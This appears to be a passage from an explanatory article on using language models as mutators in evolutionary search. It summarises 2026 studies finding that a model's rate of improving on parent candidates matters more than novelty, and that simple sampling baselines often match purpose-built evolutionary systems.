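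Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* that models that produced more novel candidate solutions did not reach better final scores. They used 15 models, now old, to mutate candidates on eight tasks, including planning routes, discovering equations and improving prompts. Each run had 30 generations of ten candidates.

The best predictor was how often a model's edit improved on the parent it received. Models that often improved on the parent did so in small steps and gradually concentrated on one promising region. Novel candidates were more likely to set a new record only when the other candidates in their generation were close together.

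These researchers also replaced some of a good mutator's edits with a poor one's. On a route-planning task and a packing task, final scores fell steadily as the poor mutator's share grew. The second model in each pair rarely improved on its parents, so this doesn't contradict the Core War result. It does mean that adding models for variety can do harm if their edits are bad.

A biased mutator can even help when its bias suits the task. The system in *EvoMO-SR* (2026) searches for equations that fit data. Replacing the model's edits with random ones made the equations less accurate, on average over five runs on two datasets. The model's edits presumably tend towards forms that are common in physics, and the equation of an oscillator is likely to have such a form.

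High scores from an evolutionary system aren't good evidence that evolution contributed much. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared purpose-built evolutionary systems with two simple methods on the same budget. One draws many independent programs from a model and keeps the best. The other generates a batch, tests it and shows the model some of the working programs before it writes the next batch. In every setting, at least one of the simple methods matched or beat the evolutionary system.

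These experiments all had a fixed goal, which favours concentrating on whatever works best. If the shop's customers began to prefer strict letters after years of rewarding generous ones, a population that still had a few strict agents could adapt by copying them. A population with none left would depend on the rewriting model to produce strict prompts again.
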